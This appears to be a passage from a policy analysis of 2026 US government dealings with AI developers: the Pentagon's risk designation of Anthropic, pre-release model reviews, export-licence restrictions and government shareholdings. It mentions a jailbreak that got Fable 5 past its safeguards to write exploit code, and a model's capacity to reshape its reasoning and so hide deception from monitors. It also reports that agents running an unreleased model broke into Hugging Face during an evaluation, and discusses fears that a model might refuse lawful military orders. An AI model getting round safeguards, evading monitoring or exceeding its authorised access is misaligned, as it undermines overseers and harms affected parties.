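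Katsas concluded from this evidence that officials could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In this case too, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates. The evidence is thin, though the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable.

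The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It held that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards. It also held that the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, justified the haste.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not think it covered an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off service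 if the government doesn't pay its bills. The government could reply that it still has to find a real security risk and show that no milder measure would work. But the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's objections about milder measures, so that requirement may not protect suppliers much.

The two rulings on the statutes are compatible. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The courts disagree more directly about retaliation, though Lin was judging Trump's and Hegseth's announcements as well as a designation, and the D.C. Circuit a narrower exclusion. Officials might have excluded Claude over a contract term and added the wider bans to punish criticism. Whatever the officials' motives, the government imposed heavy costs on a company that would not accept its terms.

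On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one better odds than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

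The § 4713 designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic can still sell to other agencies, and defence contractors can still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, a step Steptoe describes as necessary for applying the ban broadly.

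### Who decides how soldiers use AI

The government's case begins with a commander's need to know before a battle what a system will do. In that setting, software that refuses a lawful order is defective even if its maker means well. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its bans. By the government's reasoning, troops whose base is about to be overrun should not have to call a software company for permission to use a system that picks its own targets, if that is their best defence.

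Testing can reduce this danger but can't remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Engineers can't read a model's code to find everything it will refuse to do. They have to try it on realistic tasks, and a war may produce tasks that nobody thought to try.

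The government also argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can replace the president and Congress if they dislike those decisions, but they do not elect Anthropic's managers. If ten developers each wrote their own rules of war, the armed forces would have to follow ten sets of rules that voters could not repeal. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April decision that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objecting to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

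Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. It also pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The Pentagon could buy from another company, as Hegseth had emphasised, so Anthropic's refusal was not a veto on military policy.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and only one, Thayer's, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former senior national security officials, former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Their support matters because the government's case depends on military need, and many of them were once responsible for meeting it. But they can't tell from that experience how reliably Claude would perform in combat.

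The government is right that elected officials should decide which military uses are lawful, and that soldiers need dependable software. Both are good reasons to buy from another company. They may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' defence work, since a contractor could still supply the Pentagon with a targeting system built on Claude after the Pentagon cancelled its own agreement. But they don't justify barring Anthropic from civilian agencies or from unrelated business with defence contractors. Just Security criticises even the use of § 3252, arguing that officials abused a narrow power, meant to protect the most sensitive military systems, to win an argument about contract terms.

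### Both essential and a threat

At the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act and to ban Claude by designating it a security risk. The first threat implied that Claude was essential to national defence, and the second implied that using it was dangerous. Lin took the combination as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

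The two positions can be consistent. A hospital that depends on a generator that sometimes cuts out could reasonably call it both essential and dangerous. If the danger came from Anthropic's restrictions, using the DPA to remove them would have made Claude safe to rely on, and banning Claude would have been the fallback. This defence fits the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning, which concerned the effects the restrictions might have in combat.

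It does not fit what the government's lawyers claimed before Lin, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If officials had believed that in February, Anthropic's signature would not have reassured them, and they would hardly have considered forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the military.

The government's later conduct also suggests that it had little fear of sabotage. In April Anthropic offered it a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. The appeals court majority considered the government's continued work with Anthropic limited, but even limited work with a company that might sabotage its software is odd. The DPA and the designation make more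 sense as two ways of pressing Anthropic to sign.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's directive applied to every AI contract, so any rival signing a new one was supposed to accept any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused the two sides of lying about their agreement. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his description is weak evidence of what the contract allows.

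The Intercept obtained contract language about refusal rates, which is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. If OpenAI got that language removed, as it says it did, a supplier could win a concession about how its models behave, as long as it kept the disagreement private and did not insist on banning particular uses.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. After the appeals court ruled, one of those associations, CCIA, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Some companies that gained a customer from Anthropic's exclusion may therefore still have disliked the precedent.

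### The five tests

The Pentagon proposed the "any lawful use" clause and made it general policy while Anthropic was objecting. The court record contains no sign that a rival company suggested the clause or the designations. The proposal test therefore points clearly to enlistment.

The Pentagon gained contracts with fewer restrictions, but it lost a model that Hegseth had praised and had to replace it during a war. Anthropic's competitors gained sales. One Anthropic partner, for example, switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Michael was still trying to reach an agreement with Anthropic several days after OpenAI made its quick deal. The government would have had no reason to do that if the purpose of the dispute had been to get OpenAI a deal, as someone who suspects capture might think.

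Neither side won outright. The Pentagon kept Claude out of its systems, and Hegseth could punish Anthropic, but he had not made the company drop its two bans. The government was also divided. Michael was negotiating while Hegseth and Trump were announcing penalties, and other agencies soon wanted Mythos.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most the Pentagon could pay under their 2025 agreement, so Anthropic risked far more by refusing than the loss of a customer. Government lawyers noted that the company's revenue and valuation had grown since then. But Lin's injunction had been protecting Anthropic from most of the measures, and without the courts it would have found enlistment much harder to resist.

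The government penalized Anthropic for limiting how the military could use an existing model. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare is a form of restraint, because the company based it on what Claude could safely do. But the government did not order Anthropic to train a new model faster or to release one the company considered unsafe. Officials who punish a supplier for refusing a military use might tolerate a company that delays its next model, especially if they fear that model.

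The Pentagon kept its policy after Anthropic's interests changed. Anthropic had willingly supplied the Pentagon while the company's limits applied. When officials removed those limits, neither Anthropic's objections nor the loss of Claude led Hegseth to withdraw the directive. Lin's ruling removed the broadest penalties but did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

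## Government influence over the release of new models

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on Claude. In June it restricted Anthropic's newest models because it feared that users could get around their limits too easily. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, shortly after President Trump had signed an executive order under which the review of new models would be voluntary.

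### Reporting and testing before 2026

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The order required only reporting, so a company could still release a model with alarming test results. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

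Pre-release testing depended on agreements instead. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body, test new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it kept working with both companies. The Cairo Review reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined later, and that the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing this. Officials could not use these agreements to stop a release either.

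### What the June order contains

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws for wider release. The White House then drafted an executive order on such models. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

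Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

1. Agencies create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
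3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually comes after partners have had access. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and uses the full 30 days, its partners get it on 31 March. If they then have it to themselves for 13 days, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-5.6, the public gets it on 13 April.

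The order doesn't name a single tester and has no procedure for a bad test result. It also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Under the order alone, a developer could learn from the government that its model was dangerous and release it anyway.

Developers have other reasons to cooperate, though. The NSA's parent, the Pentagon, buys AI models, and the Commerce Department runs CAISI and licenses exports. In July Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the review, as S&P Global (2026) reports. No law requires companies to participate, but a company that declines has to consider what the government could do to it as a customer or a licensor.

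### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals either model without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

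The government therefore caused the suspension, even though it had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disagreed with the order but complied because it was legally binding.

The government's reason for the order is harder to establish. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, foreigners cut off by the order could still use other models to do anything dangerous that this jailbreak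 made possible. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in defending its product.

Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear why the department imposed a ban given that opinion, unless CAISI reached it only later or the department was worried about something else.

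The order may also have continued the government's feud with Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But officials soon restricted OpenAI too, and they had no such feud with it, so revenge is unlikely to have been the main reason. It may still explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

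### A weak legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that extending export controls to AI models and access to them is unprecedented. Kessler said the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one.

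Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Lutnick's ban on foreign access to Fable "novel and uncertain". He cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but barred nearly all foreign nationals, including a Canadian nurse asking about a drug interaction.

Answering a question probably doesn't export anything either. The user sees the answer but never receives the model, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign developer can train a copy of the model on huge numbers of its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. That danger is real, but export rules have not usually treated the possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release of it. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the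 order.

Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of waiting for a court to decide. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, noting that it had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

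### Who asked for the delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had shown the White House GPT-5.6 before the Fable dispute began. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). It objected to this kind of arrangement as a long-term default, but said accepting this one was the best way to reach a broad release soon.

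The stated reason was security. An unnamed source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with an early version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws, but it did not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers. OpenAI also wrote that it released the model in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might use or combine it, so the company might have chosen some delay even if officials had not stepped in.

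Accounts differ on how much pressure the government applied. Lutnick called Altman on 24 June, 12 days after his letter to Anthropic had shown Altman what he could do. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release it without that approval.

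About 20 organisations got the model on 26 June, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

The administration has contradicted itself about whether it gave permission for the releases. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World). The word "approve" is closer to what happened to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

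### What the review is for

Officials might want to examine a model before its release so that they can stop criminals and hostile states from misusing it, use it themselves before anyone else can, or make sure that its developer can control it.

| Purpose | What officials would need to find out | Does the June order name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | What an attacker could do with the model, and whether the safeguards would stop him | Partly. The test measures cyber capabilities, and prosecutors are to give priority to hacking with AI. |
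| Early access | How well the model finds and fixes security flaws | Yes. The government gets up to 30 days, followed by trusted partners. |
| Preventing loss of control | Whether the model evades monitoring or acts against its instructions | No. |

The order is most detailed about early access. It doesn't mention testing a model's safeguards, which were the issue in the Fable dispute. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents the review mainly as a way to strengthen cyber defence.

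But the same capability is useful for attack. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that gets a better model 30 days before everyone else can find flaws that nobody has had a chance to repair. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the administration has not published those limits.

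Neither the order nor the fact sheet mentions loss of control, and it was not the stated reason for either intervention. A cyber test score indicates how much damage an uncontrolled model could do, but not how likely a developer is to lose control of it. OpenAI had published a relevant result. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, Sol could reshape its written reasoning when told to in 1.3 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent for its predecessor. The rate is low, but researchers track it because they read a model's reasoning to check for deception, and a model that can control what it writes there could hide something.

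A review shortly before release may also come too late. In July, during a security evaluation that involved no customers, OpenAI's agents, some running an unreleased model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Even so, officials asked companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible.

### Whether companies shaped the review

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for these reviews. They finished on time, but the White House refused to publish the result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,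 who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Companies had a chance to influence the terms. Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies as they developed the order's approach. Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly called Trump shortly before he narrowed the order. That timing is stronger evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove that the calls caused the change. Officials had been arguing for weeks over how strict the review should be and how much of it should be mandatory, and Trump may already have agreed with the callers.

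It is less clear that the leading companies used the review to keep out competitors. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, and many companies with less advanced systems would also avoid review. Leading companies that wanted to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to choose a review that applies to themselves and exempts the newcomers.

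*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) explains that smaller companies worry customers might come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". A hospital choosing between two systems may well pick the one that federal experts have tested. Companies that were not at the meetings also don't know what the rules are, so they can't plan for when their models become capable enough to be covered. The review could plausibly favour large companies in both ways, but there is no evidence yet that any small company has lost customers because of it.

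Stigler's question about the choice of instrument applies to the exemption for open models. The exemption makes more sense if the main purpose is early access than if it is to prevent misuse. The government can download an open model like anyone else, but a developer can't withdraw one after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The exemption could also reflect the administration's support for open models, or lobbying by companies that release them. Nobody has said publicly who asked for the exemption, which is not in the June order.

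The companies also conceded a lot under pressure. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this continued older cooperation, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry if the government could switch off its products. Yet on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

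### The five tests

The results of the proposal test differ for the order and the interventions. Companies helped design the order and probably helped weaken it. The government started both interventions, although Amazon's research prompted the first. Amazon sells access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its cloud business, so it is not obvious how it would have benefited from a ban.

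The government gained early access to models, as well as staff and computing power from Anthropic. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of business from its newest models, and hundreds of millions of users lost access to a product they already had. OpenAI lost less because it had not yet released GPT-5.6. The public gained some security if the jailbreak was dangerous, but the published evidence suggests it wasn't.

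Officials prevailed in both conflicts over releases. The companies had more success earlier, when Trump was deciding what order to sign, and they obtained voluntary terms. But those terms did not protect them from a separate law on exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, which did not authorise licensing, the administration required Anthropic to get a licence under the export law.

The consequences of refusal suggest that the government enlists AI companies. If Politico's report is right, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable and then received a legal order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI agreed to a request and kept about 20 customers during the delay. But the government used its power to slow two releases, and those who forecast soft nationalization did not expect it to slow frontier development in general. Each delay lasted less than three weeks and concerned one kind of danger.

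By the end of June, Anthropic wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. In late October, the June review was still voluntary, as were the outside audits in September's White House accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Anthropic therefore did not control the policy. Other companies may still have preferred voluntary terms. So may Trump, who can threaten a company with export controls without writing rules that would also bind his own officials.

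## Government shareholdings and "national champions"

At the start of July 2026, while US officials were deciding how long to hold back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the Financial Times reported that the company had proposed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that, as a shareholder, the government would have a vested interest in such decisions.

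Before 2025 the federal government rarely bought stakes in companies except during a war or a financial crisis, and it usually had Congress's approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 businesses in which the government owns stakes, CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations counts investments rather than companies and finds 49 worth $30.8 billion, Osmonbekov reports in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026). No frontier AI developer is known to have given the government shares.

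### What a shareholding gives a government

A shareholder receives part of any dividends, can sell its shares at a profit if the company does well, and normally votes on who sits on the board. A large investor can also negotiate for a board seat or for information that other shareholders don't get. But a government may give up some of these rights when it buys shares, so two stakes of the same size can provide very different degrees of control.

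| Instrument | What the government gets | How it can influence the company | Does it profit when the company's value rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A project it wants, such as a new factory | Conditions on the money | Only through taxes |
| Contract | Goods or services | Contract terms and the prospect of more orders | Only through taxes |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | The veto | Usually only through taxes |
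| Passive shares | Dividends and resale value | Little formal influence | Yes |
| Voting shares | Dividends, resale value and votes | Votes, and perhaps a board seat | Yes |

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the Trump administration received a golden share that let it name a board member. The share also gave the administration the final say on idling plants, cutting production and moving jobs abroad, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*.

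### Intel

In August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on 11 August, and four days later Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Days after Intel CEO meets with Trump* that the administration was considering a stake in the company. On 22 August Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government 10 percent of Intel. Trump said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

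The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out, mostly in grants for building chip factories. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, which works out to about $20.50 a share. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without giving up any. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the administration has often taken ownership stakes in return for federal money in this way.

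The US government's stake in Intel gave it little formal control. Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Trump had more influence over Intel before the government held any shares, when he was demanding that the company's chief executive resign.

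The government's Intel stake has done very well as an investment. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the shares were worth more than $50 billion by May 2026. In late September, Trump put the gain at about $60 billion. Chip stocks generally rose over this period, so the profit isn't evidence that government ownership improved Intel. Trump said in May that he should have asked for more.

### Altman's offer and Sanders's bill

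The idea of a government stake in AI developers came from one of them, OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the June 2026 article that first reported the talks. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pass investment returns on to citizens. Semafor reports that Altman had in mind a mixture of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

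By July the proposal was that each leading American developer would donate 5 percent of its shares to a common fund, so the government would not have to pay for them. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the donated shares would carry voting rights.

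OpenAI had reasons to make the offer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and 55 percent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Fortune (2026) argued that giving away a small stake before the sale would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn political goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described the offer to Axios as a "political move" to win the administration's favour. OpenAI may also have hoped that the offer would help get GPT-5.6 released, but it can't have invented the idea for that purpose, because Altman first pitched it more than a year before the government delayed that model.

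Trump liked the idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said on 5 June, as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). His cabinet had not agreed on a design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Semafor found that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about giving up equity, and a person familiar with Anthropic told NOTUS that the company was not discussing it with the administration.

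There are also practical obstacles. The Intel deal used money from a law on chip factories, and Axios expects a deal with AI developers to need an act of Congress. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26 percent of it, so the company would have to decide how much say a government shareholder could have. The fund might have nothing to pay out for years, because many of these companies spend their profits on growth.

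Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and his office thinks the resulting fund could reach $7 trillion. Altman offers the public a share of the profits, but Sanders also wants to take decisions about the technology away from what he calls "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, agrees on the 50 percent figure and dismissed the smaller offers as "tip money".

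In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither the administration nor OpenAI had announced a deal by early December.

### Nvidia's leadership and a possible stake

Trump intervened much more directly at Nvidia, in which the government owned no shares. After Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump publicly argued for his return on 20 November. Over the weekend, Vice President Vance, Lutnick and Bessent helped him make the case to the directors, who voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. In its securities filing, Nvidia cited "input from senior levels of the United States government", as quoted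 in Shalev's *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security ‘Assurance' It Needed* (2026).

Hürriyet Daily News' *Why Trump wanted Jensen Huang back as Nvidia CEO* reports that Trump wanted Huang back because he worried about the fall in the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire Huang. Losing an important engineer to a rival country is a security concern of a sort. But congressional leaders in Trump's own party thought security was a reason not to bring Huang back, because the investigation into diverted chips was unfinished.

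The board asked for an assurance that Huang's return posed no threat to national security, and the administration gave one. Osmonbekov reports that Trump also said he had promised that, if Nvidia rehired Huang, the government would not punish it for possible violations of export controls or securities laws. Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump după ce Jensen Huang a fost repus* reports that he publicly urged the company to continue its internal compliance investigation. If he made the promise as he described it, the government gave up some of its power to enforce a security rule in order to choose a company's leader.

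Trump then raised the idea of buying into Nvidia. On 1 December Semafor reported that White House officials considered him serious, though he had not yet discussed it with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the government couldn't convert grants into shares, as it did with Intel, because Nvidia had no equivalent grants. The government would have to buy shares or obtain them in return for something else, such as export licences. It already takes a share of the revenue from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

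Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems, including possible charges of insider trading. The government would be trading shares in a company whose sales depend on licences that only the government can grant. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his disclosures. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

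At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for helping him (The Korea Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declines to testify on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### Would a public owner slow anything down?

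Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and delayed one of its models for safety reasons, cutting the company's value by a tenth. The table shows how much the public would lose at the March valuation with that stake, and with the 50 percent stake Sanders proposes.

| | Value before the delay | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI | $852 billion | $766.8 billion | $85.2 billion |
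| A 5 percent stake | $42.6 billion | $38.34 billion | $4.26 billion |
| A 50 percent stake | $426 billion | $383.4 billion | $42.6 billion |

If the company's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $12.50 per American with a 5 percent stake, or about $125 with a 50 percent stake. A delay of under three weeks, like GPT-5.6's, would probably cause a far smaller fall, but a delay of many months could cause one that large.

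Suppose that releasing the model on schedule carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion, so the expected damage is $10 billion. Suppose also that most of OpenAI's lost value goes to American competitors, so the country as a whole loses little from the delay. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $4.26 billion by delaying, which is less than the expected damage, so it would still do better to delay. With a 50 percent stake, it would lose $42.6 billion, and releasing on schedule would be better for its own finances.

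Altman's plan for a stake in every leading developer would change the government's incentives. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, the fund would lose on one company and gain on the other, so it would have little reason to protect either from a delay. But a rule that slowed the whole industry would reduce the value of all its holdings.

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduce the value of its investment. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He worries mainly that officials could favour companies in which the government holds shares over their competitors. He also objects that the administration built up its holdings without legislation. The Center for Strategic & International Studies, a more sympathetic think tank,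 says that such investments could make supply chains for chips and minerals more secure, though it also warns about the appearance of cronyism. Its supply chain argument applies more to Intel, which builds factories, than to OpenAI, which has no trouble finding investors.

One weakness in the conflict-of-interest argument is that the government already has a bigger financial interest in these companies than a 5 percent stake would give it. Federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits, and nobody concludes that the government can't regulate taxpayers. But a share price is visible every day, and a president can claim credit when it rises. If the fund paid dividends to households, voters would also notice what a delay cost them.

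Public ownership could also help restrain AI companies. A public shareholder with information rights could see safety test results before a release, and one with enough votes could elect directors willing to postpone it. A shareholder with five percent would rarely have enough votes to change the outcome, especially at a company that a foundation controls. The best argument for Sanders's version is that a public shareholder with half the shares could decide almost anything. But the officials casting those votes might want faster development, because of China or because they want the models for the military.

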